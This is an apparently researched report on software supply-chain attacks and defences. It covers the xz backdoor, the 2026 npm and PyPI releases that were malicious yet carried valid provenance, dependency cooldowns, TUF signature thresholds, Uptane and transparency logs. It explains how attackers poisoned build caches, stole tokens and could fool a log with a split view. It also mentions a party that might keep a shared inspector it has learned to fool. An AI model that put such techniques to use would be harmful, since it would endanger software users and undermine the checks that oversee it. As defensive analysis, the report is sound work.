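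Freund thought it less likely that the committer's computer had been compromised, because the committer had discussed the supposed fixes on several mailing lists. The Jansen account also counts against a late takeover. In June 2023 it supplied a feature that the backdoor needed, then disappeared and came back nine months later to promote the infected release. Lins and colleagues speculate that an organisation with stable funding was responsible, given how long and complex the attack was. That is plausible, but a patient individual could have done most of what is on record. The late-takeover theory would matter most for prevention, because if it were true, vetting Jia Tan in 2022 would have turned up nothing.

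### Competing diagnoses

Many people blamed the world's reliance on unpaid, isolated maintainers. Schneier on Security's *Backdoor in XZ Utils That Almost Happened* calls the case "a systems problem" and says Collin is not at fault. Mastronardi points out that large companies pay most of the engineers who write the Linux kernel, while many small components that everything also depends on get little support. Lins and colleagues add that a well-paid maintainer has more time to review changes and costs more to bribe.

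Money could have made Collin less dependent on the first capable person who offered to help. It would not have exposed Jia Tan, whose visible work was good, and SolarWinds was compromised despite having hundreds of paid engineers. After the attack, a long-standing contributor from Gentoo became the second maintainer, and Przymus and Durieux counted 322 participants in the project, compared with 19 active developers in the last phase before the attack.

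Others blamed Jia Tan's anonymity. Debian's maintainers meet in person and check one another's identity documents before they admit a new key. Lins and colleagues suggest that projects could require new maintainers to have a government-backed digital identity. This would have stopped a purely invented person and given the police someone to look for. It would help less against an intelligence service that can supply a real person, or an attacker who bribes or blackmails someone with valid documents. Public identification could also endanger maintainers of privacy tools in some countries.

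The most technical recommendation is that distributions stop relying on tarballs that a maintainer packs by hand. Lins and colleagues traced where Debian gets the source code for about 61 packages that popular internet-facing servers depend on. Only ten came straight from the archives that the hosting site generates from the repository. The team couldn't determine the exact origin of nine, and the rest came from separately prepared tarballs or other channels.

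Changing this is hard. Malka, a developer of the NixOS distribution, explains that NixOS had to build xz from the tarball because the tools needed to build it from the repository themselves depend on xz. Honest tarballs also often differ from their repositories, so simply comparing the two would raise many false alarms. And Jia Tan could have tried to put his trigger in the repository instead. In late February he added a small typo there that disabled a security feature of the xz command. Collin is listed as the committer, and although Jia Tan could have forged that, Cox thinks it more likely that Collin missed the typo.

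The last diagnosis is that too many programs load code they do not need. The SSH server loaded a compression library into a process with full control of the machine just to send a short message when it started. Removing this dependency took little work, and systemd's developers had done it before the backdoor was discovered. But that would have protected only the SSH server. The Linux kernel also contains xz code, and on 20 March, eight days before the discovery, Collin proposed listing Jia Tan beside himself as a maintainer of that code.

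## Malicious releases with valid signatures and provenance

Jia Tan could hide a script in the xz tarball because he packed it himself. Many projects now use a build service to package their releases. The service also produces a provenance attestation, a signed statement of the source, build system and steps used to produce the package. The attestation is meant to let anyone check that a package came from the project's public repository rather than someone's laptop. In 2026 attackers found several ways to publish malicious packages that passed this check.

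### How a package gets its attestation

For a JavaScript package with its source on GitHub, a release to the npm registry goes roughly like this:

1. A maintainer merges a change. This starts a workflow, a set of build instructions stored in the repository, on a temporary machine that GitHub provides.
2. GitHub gives the job a short-lived identity token, a signed message that names the repository, workflow and branch.
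3. The job presents the token to Sigstore, a free signing service, which returns a certificate for the same identity.
4. The job signs a statement containing the package's hash, the repository, the commit and the workflow. Sigstore records the signature in a public log.
5. The job uploads the package and the statement to npm. The maintainers have told npm in advance which repository and workflow may publish the package, an arrangement called trusted publishing. npm checks the token against that setting, then checks the signature and the hash.
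6. After downloading the package, a user can run a command that checks the signatures again.

Before trusted publishing, projects uploaded releases with a long-lived token, which a thief could use months after stealing it. PyPI, the main Python registry, has also introduced trusted publishing.

The statement uses a format from in-toto, an open framework for recording how software is made. It lists the files it covers, with their hashes, and contains claims about them, which can describe a build, a code review or a security scan. A project's owner can also use in-toto to sign a layout, which lists the steps of a release and who may perform each one. Whoever performs a step signs the hashes of the files that went in and came out, so users can detect a file altered between steps. Tampering within a step is harder to catch. For example, a hash of SolarWinds' source taken just before compiling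 would not have revealed SUNSPOT's swap.

SLSA, the industry specification, grades builds by how hard their provenance is to fake. Level 1 requires only that provenance exists. Level 2 requires a hosted build service and a signature. Level 3 adds isolation, so one build cannot influence another and code running in a build cannot reach the signing credentials. SLSA (2026), analyzing an attack in May, put npm's built-in provenance at Level 2, where users have to trust every developer who can influence the project's builds, rather than the platform, as at Level 3. A project on GitHub can reach Level 3 by calling a shared workflow instead of writing its own, but whoever controls the shared workflow could still corrupt the result. Five rival parties who wanted Level 3 provenance for an inspector would first have to agree on who runs the platform.

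A valid Level 2 attestation therefore proves only that whoever signed this hash held an identity token that GitHub had issued to a run of this workflow in this repository. It does not prove that the workflow's own steps made the file. Level 3 provenance supports that conclusion too, if the platform works as promised, and is therefore good evidence that the artifact was made from the declared inputs. No build level covers whether those inputs are harmless or whether the account's real owner pushed the commit.

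The repository's identity has also been unreliable. In October 2026, GitHub fixed a flaw that had left more than 1,500 packages open to takeover. According to Spcnet.it's *npm Trusted Publishing sotto attacco* (2026), trusted publishing relied on repository names, and when a project renamed its repository, someone else could take the old name.

### A failed build that published 84 packages

TanStack is a family of free libraries for building websites. On 11 May 2026, an intruder in its build process published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages without stealing a maintainer's account or getting a code change accepted. TanStack explains how this happened in a report that traeai reposted as *Postmortem* (2026).

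The attacker proposed a change from a copy of the repository. An automatic job built the proposed version to measure how the change affected the library's size, which ran the attacker's code before any maintainer had approved it. That code altered the project's cache, a store of downloaded components that GitHub keeps between builds to save time. The attacker then removed the changes from the proposal and closed it. Almost eight hours later, a maintainer merged an unrelated fix, and the release workflow loaded the altered cache. Malicious code from the cache read the build machine's memory, took the identity token and uploaded packages directly to npm.

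The workflow never reached its publishing step, because the malicious code had broken the project's tests. The attestations still named the correct repository, workflow and branch, so a user who accepted only packages from the expected builder would have accepted these. SLSA argues that a Level 3 platform would have blocked the attack by keeping the cache and the token out of the attacker's reach. Standard verification tools don't check how a run ended, but SLSA points out that both runs failed and that an alert for packages published by failed runs would have exposed the attack within minutes.

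An outside researcher posted a full analysis about 20 to 30 minutes after the uploads. TanStack had no alarm of its own and thought it had been lucky, because an attacker who left the tests intact could have continued for hours more. The attacker had also reused published attack code, including the comment crediting its author, which made the malware easier to recognise.

The attack was detected quickly but still did harm. TanStack could not delete most of the bad versions because npm's rules don't allow it when other packages depend on them, so users could still install those versions until npm's staff stepped in. Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, was hit the same day, and an outside firm began investigating its systems on 1 June.

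Similar attacks continued after the publicity. On 1 June, an attacker published malicious versions of 32 Red Hat packages within 72 seconds, again through trusted publishing (Mascellino, *Attackers Hijack Red Hat npm Scope to Steal Cloud Secrets*, 2026). In August, ten malicious versions of a code-generation tool appeared on npm, all with valid provenance (Socket, *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack*, 2026).

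### Stolen accounts that followed the rules

An attacker with a maintainer's access can get a valid attestation for a malicious release without tampering with the build. *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (Mascellino, 2026) reports the security firm CloudSEK's findings on one such attack, against the npm package dforge-mcp. On 9 September 2026, the attacker used a maintainer's account for 105 minutes. They edited the release workflow to run on any change to the main branch, then edited it again to publish without supervision. GitHub built the malicious version from the attacker's commit, and the attestation correctly named that commit. CloudSEK concluded that provenance shows where an artefact was built but not whether its source code can be trusted.

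The Source Track, a newer part of SLSA, addresses this weakness by recording how each commit entered the repository, including whether it met the review requirements. Users can refuse packages that lack this evidence. The dforge-mcp thief could push directly to the main branch, so a policy that required a second reviewer might well have blocked the release. Such a policy would be less effective against a thief who holds several accounts.

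LiteLLM, a tool that connects programs to many companies' AI models, suffered that kind of theft in its second compromise of the year. In March, attackers had used a stolen upload token to publish malicious versions on PyPI. The project then adopted trusted publishing and, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), a new release pipeline with isolated environments and stronger security gates. One benefit of the change, as PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains, is that users can notice when a release has bypassed the usual workflow, but the attacker in the second compromise used that workflow.

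*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) traces the October attack to a key that the company had accidentally published in May. Staff removed the key from view but never revoked it. On 10 October the attacker used it to enter an internal tool, found a token there that gave full control of the company's GitHub repositories, and then stole two engineers' tokens. After failing to get a change to the release system approved, the attacker used the owner's token to switch off the restriction, then started the release with one stolen token and approved it with another.

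Until that week, approval had required a special account locked to a physical device in the company's office. To ship fixes faster, the company then relaxed the rule so that any two engineers could start and approve a release. Wang acknowledges that the attacker could have removed the rule himself, but the company thinks he used separate accounts because that would look normal in the logs. Requiring two approvals gave little protection because the attacker got both tokens in one intrusion, and a third token could override the rule.

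LiteLLM's official pipeline built and signed the malicious version, according to KIberblick's *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (2026). Users downloaded it about 49,000 times. Martin's *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (2026) reported that the attacker was trying stolen Amazon cloud credentials within four and a half hours of the upload.

### Thieves and cultivated maintainers

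Nobody seems to have published a dataset that compares how many malicious releases come from stolen accounts and how many come from maintainers who, like Jia Tan, earned trust in order to abuse it. Most recent reports involve stolen accounts. In November 2026, attackers used compromised maintainer accounts to publish malicious versions of bee-js and a related desktop program, according to Socket's *Malicious bee-js npm Release and Swarm Desktop Releases Deliver SleepyDuck Ethereum C2* (2026). The npm attacks that Amazon linked to North Korea also involved compromised accounts, so even a state-backed group may see little reason to spend years earning a project's trust.

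Stealing a maintainer's access is much faster than earning it. The LiteLLM attacker needed eleven days from first entry to release, while Jia Tan spent more than two years on xz. But a thief has to act before the real owner notices, and can't easily spend weeks answering questions in the owner's name. Jia Tan could answer questions for that long because people expected him to.

Detection times differed partly because the malicious code behaved differently. The LiteLLM and TanStack malware collected passwords and keys from every machine it reached and sent them out, which left researchers plenty of evidence to find. The xz backdoor stayed inactive until someone with the right key connected. A thief could also plant a backdoor that stays inactive, and would then be much harder to catch than the LiteLLM and TanStack cases suggest.

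### Waiting before installing

In the cases with good records, somebody noticed the malicious release within two hours.

| Release | Time to first report or discovery | Time to removal |
|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | 1 hour 19 minutes | 2 hours 32 minutes |
| telnyx, March 2026 | 1 hour 45 minutes | 3 hours 42 minutes |
| TanStack, May 2026 | 20 to 30 minutes | Hours, for most versions |
| LiteLLM, October 2026 | Under 1 hour 20 minutes | 1 hour 43 minutes on PyPI |

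The March campaign also compromised the telnyx package. The first xz backdoor went unreported for 33 days before Freund raised the alert, more than 400 times as long as the telnyx malware. The dforge-mcp case is harder to compare. Its malicious version was the latest one for less than 36 minutes, but no public advisory had appeared by the time CloudSEK published its analysis, eleven days after the release.

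These times suggest a simple defence, which is to set installation tools to ignore any version younger than, for example, three days. PyPI calls this a dependency cooldown. Three days is nearly twenty times as long as the telnyx malware stayed available. The potential benefit is large because many systems install new versions immediately. PyPI estimates that 40 to 50 per cent of LiteLLM installations during the March attack automatically fetched the latest version. Users downloaded the malicious versions more than 119,000 times in about two and a half hours.

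Waiting leaves users exposed when the new version fixes a security flaw that attackers already know about. Some update tools therefore skip the waiting period for security fixes, which gives attackers a reason to present a malicious release as an urgent fix. The accounts that pressed Debian to adopt xz 5.6.1 used a similar pretext.

A waiting period also works only if somebody examines the release in the meantime. Security firms scan new packages without having to be attacked first, so they can protect everyone else. But PyPI received 13 reports from concerned users about LiteLLM in March, and Freund found the xz backdoor because he was running it. If everyone had waited three days, discoveries that depended on use would have come later. A three-day wait would not have stopped the xz backdoor. Most Linux users were protected because their distributions take months to move new versions into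 stable releases.

The five parties with a shared inspector could agree to wait before installing new weights, but far fewer people could check them during the wait. Thousands of people can download a public package, and scanners can compare it with known malware. Only the parties' own experts could examine a secret inspector, and while they worked, the old version would stay in use with whatever weaknesses had prompted the update.

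### Attacks that nobody has found

Case reports include only attacks that somebody detected, so they make detection look faster and more reliable than it is. They also usually measure detection time from the publication of the malicious release. The LiteLLM attacker had been inside the company's systems for eleven days by then. In October, Kovacs (2026), in *Hijacked Developer Account Used to Plant Stealer in OVHcloud CLI*, reported that an attacker had used a developer's account to replace release files of OVHcloud's command-line tool. Researchers traced the compromise of the account back to March.

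An invented example shows how strong this bias could be. Suppose attackers publish 100 noisy malicious releases and 100 quiet ones, spread evenly over a year. Researchers find every noisy one within a day, while each quiet one has a 10 per cent chance of discovery per year. By the end of the year, the quiet releases have been out for six months on average, so researchers have found about five of them. The public record would then contain about 105 attacks, 95 per cent of them caught within a day. A three-day wait would seem to stop nearly every attack on that record, but it would stop only about half of all the attacks.

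## Update systems that need several signatures

Several of the 2026 thefts required only one stolen account or token. A signature threshold makes such thefts harder by requiring at least *k* of *n* named keyholders to sign an update before it is valid. The Update Framework (TUF), a free specification for checking updates before installing them, is built around this idea. It developed from Thandy, an updater for the privacy network Tor. Mathewson (2009) wrote that Thandy could handle a stolen key "relatively gracefully".

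*Survivable Key Compromise in Software Update Systems* (Samuel, Mathewson and colleagues, 2010) surveyed software updaters and found that every one that checked signed files accepted the signature of a single key. The paper also describes two break-ins from 2008. An intruder got into the server that signed packages for the Fedora distribution, where staff typed the passphrase that unlocked the key. Fedora issued a new key, but delivered it in a package signed with the old one, which the intruder might have had. At Red Hat, special hardware protected the key, but the intruder got the system to sign malicious versions of OpenSSH, the program that the xz attacker targeted sixteen years later. Red Hat then had no secure way to make users' machines reject those versions.

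### Four attacks, three of which need no stolen key

The specification of The Update Framework lists ten attacks, and four of them explain most of the design. In an arbitrary software attack, the user's machine installs whatever file the attacker supplies, for which he normally needs a signing key. The other three use genuine files with valid signatures:

- In a rollback attack, the attacker offers an old version with a known flaw, and the machine accepts it as an update.
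- In a freeze attack, he keeps sending the same outdated list of releases, so the machine never learns of a security fix.
- In a mix-and-match attack, he combines files that were never current at the same time, such as this month's program and last year's flawed library.

An attacker who runs a mirror server or controls the user's connection can try all three against an updater that checks only whether a signature is valid.

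A shared inspector would be unusually exposed to rollback and freezing. Unlike most computer users, party C might not want updates, because it might prefer an old inspector that it had learned to fool. C would also control the building, the network connection and perhaps the clock. Samuel and colleagues warn that a machine with the wrong time may not notice that its information has expired, so the sealed hardware would need a time source that C could not alter.

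### Four roles with separate keys

TUF divides the authority to publish an update among four roles. Each role signs a small file of metadata about the updates.

| Role | What its file contains | Where its keys belong |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The public keys and threshold of every role, including its own | Offline, with several people |
| Targets | The name, size and hash of each file that users may install | Offline, ideally with several people |
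| Snapshot | The current version number of every targets file | Offline in the specification, often online in practice |
| Timestamp | The version number and hash of the latest snapshot file | Online, usually a single key |

A server holds an online key and signs with it automatically, so anyone who takes over the server can use the key. An offline key is on a disconnected machine or hardware token, and a person has to fetch it. TUF requires a newly signed timestamp file every few days or even hours, which is practical only with an online key. It therefore gives the timestamp key very little power.

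The targets role can also delegate by authorising another set of keys to sign for some of the files. Samuel and colleagues tried this in a PyPI prototype that gave each of more than 8,000 libraries its own role. A thief with one developer's key could then have tampered only with that developer's libraries. The drawback was a snapshot file of about 1.5 megabytes that changed with every release. Compression reduced it to 460 kilobytes, roughly what Python's installer already downloaded on each run.

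### One update check

Suppose a machine last checked for updates a month ago. It has version 4 of the root file, which originally came with the updater, and remembers the version numbers of the other files it saw. The check now goes as follows:

1. The machine notes the time and asks for version 5 of the root file. If there is one, it must have enough signatures from the keys listed in version 4 and enough from those listed in version 5. The machine then asks for version 6, and continues until it finds no newer file. It stops if the last one has expired.
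2. It downloads the timestamp file and checks the signature, the expiry date and the version number. A lower number than last time suggests a rollback, and an expired file suggests a freeze. If the number is unchanged, there is nothing new and the check ends.
3. It downloads the snapshot file and compares it with the hash in the timestamp file. It checks the signature and expiry date, and confirms that no targets file has disappeared from the list or gone back to a lower version.
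4. It downloads the targets file, whose version must match the one in the snapshot. This prevents mix-and-match attacks. The machine counts the valid signatures and accepts the file only if they reach the threshold. Each key counts once, so a thief cannot reach three by signing three times.
5. It downloads the update itself, stops if the file is longer than the targets file allows, and compares its hash with the listed one. Only then does the installer get access to the file.

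These steps do not depend on what the update contains. The specification calls the files "opaque", and a file of weights would go through the same checks as a program.

### Replacing keys

The double signature in the first step lets a project change its keyholders without asking users to trust anyone the old keyholders haven't approved. If version 1 of the root file requires two signatures and version 2 requires three, then at least two of the old keyholders and three of the new ones must sign version 2. A machine that has been switched off for years can catch up by checking each version in order. In an interview with a developer of TUF tools, Open Source Security (2025) points out that open-source projects need to be able to change keyholders because their release managers change.

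The remaining keyholders can also remove a stolen key, as long as the thief has fewer keys than the threshold. If he has enough root keys, he can appoint himself to every role. The project would then have to send out new root keys by some other route, and the specification advises assuming that the thief has already taken over users' machines.

Expiry dates limit how long an attacker can exploit old metadata. Samuel and colleagues suggest that the timestamp expire after a day or two if mirrors update daily, the targets file after about the usual gap between releases, and the root after perhaps several years. Shorter periods leave less time for a freeze attack, but they force keyholders to use their keys more often, and legitimate updates stop if the keyholders miss a date.

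### What a thief can do with each role

Because authority is divided this way, a thief usually needs the keys of several roles. He also needs a way to answer requests from users' machines, for example by controlling a mirror.

| Roles the thief controls | What he can do |
|---|---|
| Timestamp | Freeze users on old information until another file expires |
| Snapshot | Nothing yet |
| Targets | Nothing yet |
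| Timestamp and snapshot | Freeze users, or mix versions |
| Timestamp, snapshot and targets | Install malicious software |
| Root | All of these |

The protection in the third row is weaker if a server signs the snapshot and timestamp automatically. A thief with enough targets keys may then only have to upload a malicious list and wait for the server to sign the rest. Samuel and colleagues acknowledge that in that case the targets role has "essentially full responsibility" for what users install. They recommend thresholds for root and targets, and consider a single key enough for snapshot and timestamp.

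### Three signatures out of five

TUF's thresholds work differently from threshold cryptography. In threshold cryptography, each of *n* people has a share of one private key. Any *k* of them can combine their shares to produce one signature, which users check against one public key. In TUF, each keyholder has their own complete key, and the metadata file contains *k* separate signatures. Samuel and colleagues chose separate signatures because they were simple to build and because many threshold schemes required an impractical key setup. Each signature makes the file larger, but three or five take up little space. Separate signatures also show which keyholders approved a release, whereas a combined signature usually does not.

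The benefit against theft is easy to calculate if thefts are independent. Suppose each of five keys has a 5% chance of being stolen in a given year. A 3-of-5 rule fails if a thief gets three, four or five of them:

10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.00116

That is about 0.12% a year, 43 times lower than the 5% for a single key. The same rule protects against accidents. If each keyholder instead has a 5% chance of losing their key, the chance of losing too many to sign is also 0.12%. A 5-of-5 rule would be almost impossible to defeat by theft, but the project would have a 23% chance of being unable to publish.

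The calculation assumes that the project replaces stolen keys each year. If nobody notices the thefts and the same keys stay in use for five years, each key has a 23% chance of being stolen, and the chance that a thief collects three rises to 8%. Replacing all the keys every year would keep the five-year risk at about 0.6%, so regular replacement is worth the effort even when nobody suspects a theft.

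If there is also a 1% yearly chance of an event that defeats all five keys together, such as a flaw in the hardware that stores them, the total risk rises to about 1.1%, and the shared event accounts for nine-tenths of it. Requiring more signatures hardly helps, because the event defeats every key and the risk stays at 1% even under a 5-of-5 rule. These percentages are invented, and Samuel and colleagues say that nobody can clearly quantify the risk to a key. But the conclusion holds whenever a shared failure is more likely than three separate thefts, a condition that is easily met when three separate thefts have a chance of about one in 860.

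It is easy to expose several keys to the same failure by accident. Samuel and colleagues warn that a small organisation with many keys will probably store them together, which makes them no safer than one key. They recommend keeping the keys on separate machines with separate passwords, and generating them with different software.

### Thresholds in use

Sigstore, the signing service behind npm's attestations, uses TUF to distribute the keys and certificates its users rely on. According to CNCF's *Announcing the Sigstore Root Key ceremony* (2021), Sigstore chose its first five keyholders from different companies, industries and regions, and they were to create their keys on hardware tokens during a live stream. As of March 2025, three of five named people had to sign the root and targets files, while a single online key signed each of the other files (Sigstore, 2025).

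The mix of employers and countries makes it less likely that one burglary or court order reaches three keyholders. But according to Sigstore's documentation, the root and targets signers all use YubiKeys, so a serious flaw in that product could affect all five. Keyholders who follow Sigstore's instructions also install the same signing tool.

Sigstore's expiry dates depart from the 2010 advice. In the March 2025 list, the timestamp lasted a week and the root file lasted until 19 August, but the snapshot and targets files did not expire until 2035. Someone who stole the timestamp key and controlled a user's connection could therefore have kept that user from seeing new updates for almost five months, until the root file expired. Changing the root can also cause compatibility problems. Before one update, Sigstore had to tell people with version 1 of its main tool to upgrade, and its Rust tool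 could not read the new format.

TUF lets a project accept a single signature. In June 2026, Thomson Reuters (2026) ran a TUF repository in which one person's signature was enough for both root and targets. The Rust Project, which maintains the Rust programming language, was still testing TUF in prototypes, and people often signed its artifacts with old keys on their own laptops.

PyPI has been trying to adopt TUF for more than a decade. In *PEP 458*, Kuppusamy, Diaz and colleagues (2013) proposed that the registry automatically sign all its packages with keys kept on its own servers. This would protect users from a malicious mirror or delivery network, but not from someone who took over PyPI itself. Python's developers approved the plan by 2020, after a delay to find funding. It had still not reached production in 2024, according to the abstract of a talk at EuroPython (2024), and its official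 status was still "Accepted" in early 2026. The work also led to RSTUF, a tool that other registries can use, which de Araujo (2025) declared ready for production in *RSTUF v1.0.0 Release*.

Part of the delay comes from ordinary engineering problems. *Implement PEP-458* (jku, 2020), a request to add TUF to Python's installer, pip, was still blocked in May 2025 because the work on the registry was unfinished. A pip maintainer had also objected that pip's code was already so complex that the core team struggled to follow it.

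Some participants in the Python community's discussion of *PEP 458* also doubted its benefit. One pointed out that the plan would neither prevent nor identify a malicious package published through the normal process. A member of Python's security response team added that, as far as they knew, nobody had ever corrupted PyPI's stored data in a way that TUF would detect, while people uploaded malicious packages every day. The LiteLLM releases support this objection, since PyPI would have signed them automatically because they came from an authorised account or workflow. A second proposal would let developers sign their own packages, but Python's developers put off discussing it until they had approved *PEP 458*.

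### Formal analysis of updates for vehicles

The Uptane standard adapts TUF for cars, which contain many small computers that control functions such as braking. It uses a director repository, which specifies the software each vehicle should install, and an image repository, which supplies the files and a second set of metadata. The car's computers compare the two sets of metadata, so tampering by an attacker who controls only one repository should cause a mismatch. Automotive Grade Linux, a system used by manufacturers including Toyota and Ford, was integrating Uptane in 2024.

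Lorch, Larraz and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive, Automated Security Analysis of the Uptane Automotive Over-the-Air Update Framework*, translated version 2.1 of the Uptane standard into a mathematical model. They defined eight properties, such as resistance to freeze attacks, and nine kinds of attacker, then had software check each of the 72 combinations. It reached an answer in 69 and proved in 14 of these that no attack existed in the model. It also found eleven vulnerabilities, six of them new. The Uptane standards body confirmed the new ones, which could let an attacker block updates or make a vehicle install the wrong software.

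The analysis concentrated on the weaker computers in a car, which may check only the director's targets file. Much of Uptane's protection comes from comparing two repositories, and a computer that skips the comparison loses that protection. *Towards a Formal Verification of Secure* (2025), a similar analysis of another vehicle design, reports that the design meets its essential security requirements. Proofs like these are good evidence about the messages in a protocol, within the assumptions of the model. None of the eight Uptane properties covers whether the manufacturer's own software is harmful.

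There is much less evidence from real attacks. Nobody seems to have published a case in which a thief stole one or two TUF root keys and the threshold stopped the attack. That could mean that thresholds deter thieves, or that thieves have easier targets.

### SolarWinds and xz with five keyholders

If SolarWinds had required signatures from three of five keyholders in 2020, each signer would probably have received the hash of the same Orion build, confirmed that it came from the company's build system, and signed. The backdoor would have had three valid signatures instead of one, without any key being stolen. A keyholder would have had reason to refuse only after an independent check, such as rebuilding Orion from source on another machine.

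Samuel and colleagues partly anticipated this. They count an attacker who can get any file signed as having stolen the key. By that definition, SUNSPOT would have stolen all five keys at once, which is the 1% event in the calculation above. But they also assume that a project manages its own code securely, and they leave that process out of scope.

In the xz case, Jia Tan would probably have been a keyholder. Collin trusted him to publish releases, so Collin could have added Jia Tan's key through TUF's normal procedure, and every user's machine would have accepted the change. If both had been required to sign, Collin would have been involved in each release. But he would still have signed the tarball if he had checked only that it came from Jia Tan and had arrived intact. He might have found a reason to refuse only if he had compared it with the repository.

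TUF would have been more useful after the discovery. Keyholders could have signed a new targets file that dropped the malicious release and listed the last clean one. Users' machines would have accepted the older program, because TUF checks for rollbacks in the version numbers of the metadata. An attacker could not then have offered those machines the malicious list again. Before the discovery, a defence against freezing would have helped the attacker, since in both cases the newest version was the dangerous one. But TUF leaves the decision to install to the updater, so a cautious user can learn about a release at once and still wait.

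### When more signers means more judgement

Besides protecting their keys, keyholders could examine every release before signing it. Suppose all five are honest and each has some chance of noticing a backdoor and refusing to sign. The table gives the chance that a malicious release still gets enough signatures, again with invented numbers.

| Rule | Each keyholder notices 30% of backdoors | Each notices 90% |
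|---|---|---|
| One keyholder signs | 70% | 10% |
| Three of five must sign, and all rely on the same test | 70% | 10% |
| Three of five must sign, and each checks independently | 84% | 0.9% |
| All five must sign, and each checks independently | 17% | 0.001% |

If everyone relies on the same test result, five keyholders are no better than one. Independent checks help a great deal when each is good, but a 3-of-5 rule passes the release whenever any three keyholders miss the backdoor. The rule therefore does worse than a single examiner once each keyholder's chance of missing it exceeds one half. The formula is the same as for theft, with a 70% chance of failure in place of 5%. Keyholders could easily miss a backdoor as well hidden as the one in xz more than half the time.

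A 3-of-5 rule lets a project publish when two keyholders are on holiday, but it therefore also lets the project publish when two have refused to sign. TUF's metadata records signatures but not objections, so a user's machine that finds three valid signatures has no record that two people refused. A project that wants to use its keyholders' judgement would need a further rule that one reasoned objection stops the release until someone has investigated it. This would let any keyholder delay updates, which would matter more if the keyholders were rivals.

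Even careful independent checks cover only the file that the keyholders saw. Three dishonest keyholders, or a thief with three keys, could still send one victim a different file under the same version number if they also controlled the snapshot and timestamp keys. The update check would not detect this because it doesn't compare the files that different machines receive.

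## Public logs of released software

When an attacker sends a special version of an update to one victim, the victim's signature check passes, and researchers who examine the normal version find nothing wrong. *Binaries Under Doormats*, a post about Android's release logs by the Google employee davek, lists three ways such a version could reach a phone: an intruder in the supply chain, a dishonest insider, and a secret court order that forces the company to push a backdoored update. Somebody working for C, one of the five parties, could send a corrupted inspector to C's site alone. The other four could study their own copies for years without finding anything.

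Reviewing a release is worth little if the reviewer's copy may differ from the user's. Cox and Valsorda (2019) proposed the checksum database for the Go programming language to address this problem. One option was to have three or five organisations vouch for each release and to accept the majority's answer. But this was expensive, and an attacker who secretly took over a majority could use false certificates against a few chosen victims without being caught. They decided to focus on detection and chose a transparency log, which is a public, append-only list of releases that its operator cannot rewrite without leaving evidence.

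### How a log proves what it contains

If the log were a plain list of hashes, the operator could edit an old line, and users would have to download the whole list again to check for edits. For a billion releases, that would be about 32 gigabytes. A Merkle tree, which combines many hashes into one, lets users check for edits by downloading much less data.

Take a log with four entries, each giving the name, version and hash of one release.

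1. The operator hashes each entry, which gives h1, h2, h3 and h4.
2. It joins h1 and h2 and hashes the pair to get h12. It does the same with h3 and h4 to get h34.
3. It joins h12 and h34 and hashes that pair to get the root, h1234.

Drawn as a tree, the four hashes form the bottom row, h12 and h34 sit above them, and the root is at the top. Changing one letter of entry 3 changes h3, then h34, then the root. The operator signs the root together with the number of entries. The result, called a signed tree head, commits the operator to the complete list.

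Someone who has downloaded the release in entry 3 needs only two more hashes, h4 and h12, called the inclusion proof, to confirm that the release is in the log. Their computer calculates h3, combines it with h4 to get h34, combines that with h12, and compares the result with the signed root. To forge a proof, an attacker would have to find different data with the same hash, and nobody knows how to do that with the hash functions in use.

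Each time the log doubles in size, the tree gains one row and an inclusion proof gains one hash. A tree with 30 rows above the entries can hold 2³⁰ entries, or about a billion. The proof for a log that size has 30 hashes of 32 bytes each, for a total of 960 bytes.

A consistency proof shows that a newer tree still contains all of an older one. If the operator adds entries 5 and 6, their hashes combine into h56, and the new root is the hash of h1234 and h56. A user who remembers h1234 needs only h56 to check the new root. If the operator had altered entry 2, h1234 and h56 would not hash to the new root. The proof needs a few more hashes when the number of entries in the old tree is not a power of two, such as five, but it is never much longer than an inclusion proof.

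A malicious release can be added to the log like any other. The proofs only stop the operator from quietly removing or changing its entry afterwards. Somebody still has to notice the entry, usually with a monitor, a program that reads every new entry and raises an alert about unexpected ones.

### One log with two histories

A dishonest log operator can present a split view by keeping two trees. It shows one to the public and the monitors, and shows the victim another that also lists the malicious release. Each tree passes its own inclusion and consistency checks.

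The operator then has to keep the victim on the false tree permanently. The victim's machine stores the last tree head it saw, so a single request that reaches the public tree will fail the consistency check. Go's installer keeps that record separate from its downloaded packages, and the usual command for clearing the packages does not delete it. Two conflicting tree heads signed by the operator also prove that the operator cheated or lost control of its key.

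Cox and Valsorda also tried to make victims harder to single out. They explain that the operator of an older log could show the victim only trees with an even number of entries and everyone else only trees with an odd number, then recognise the victim by the tree size in later requests. Go's users instead download fixed blocks of hashes, called tiles, and their requests do not reveal the size of the last tree they saw.

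A victim who only ever sees the false tree still gets no warning. Witnesses remedy this by storing the last tree head they signed for a log and cosigning a new one only after checking that the two are consistent. Under *tlog cosignature*, a specification for these signatures, a user's machine can require cosignatures from several witnesses before accepting an inclusion proof.

Requiring more cosignatures makes it harder for the operator to get two conflicting tree heads accepted. If there are *n* witnesses and users require *k* cosignatures, the two tree heads need 2*k* cosignatures between them, so at least 2*k* − *n* witnesses must have signed both. With five witnesses, the operator needs one dishonest witness when *k* is 3 and three when *k* is 4. When *k* is 2, it needs none, because it can show one tree to two honest witnesses and the other tree to two more. It may also need none if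 users and monitors rely on entirely different groups of witnesses.

Witnesses do not judge what is in a log. Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* points out that a witness to a firmware log could not tell whether the firmware was legitimate. Witnessing therefore takes few resources, and one witness can serve many unrelated logs. The post describes 15 small hardware witnesses held by trusted custodians, but a single team, TrustFabric, is responsible for all of them. As with Sigstore's YubiKeys, one flaw could affect them all. The post calls for more independent operators.

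### Five logs and who checks them

Logs of this kind now cover website certificates, software packages, phones and an AI service. In practice, they differ mainly in who checks for an entry and when.

| System | What an entry records | Who checks for it |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate Transparency | A website's certificate | The browser, which accepts a log's signed promise to add it |
| Go checksum database | The hash of one version of a package | Go's installer, before it accepts a new package |
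| Rekor | A signature and the identity behind it | Sigstore's verification tools |
| Android binary transparency | A system image or a Google app | Anyone who runs Google's tools |
| Apple's Private Cloud Compute | The software on Apple's AI servers | The user's device, before it sends any data |

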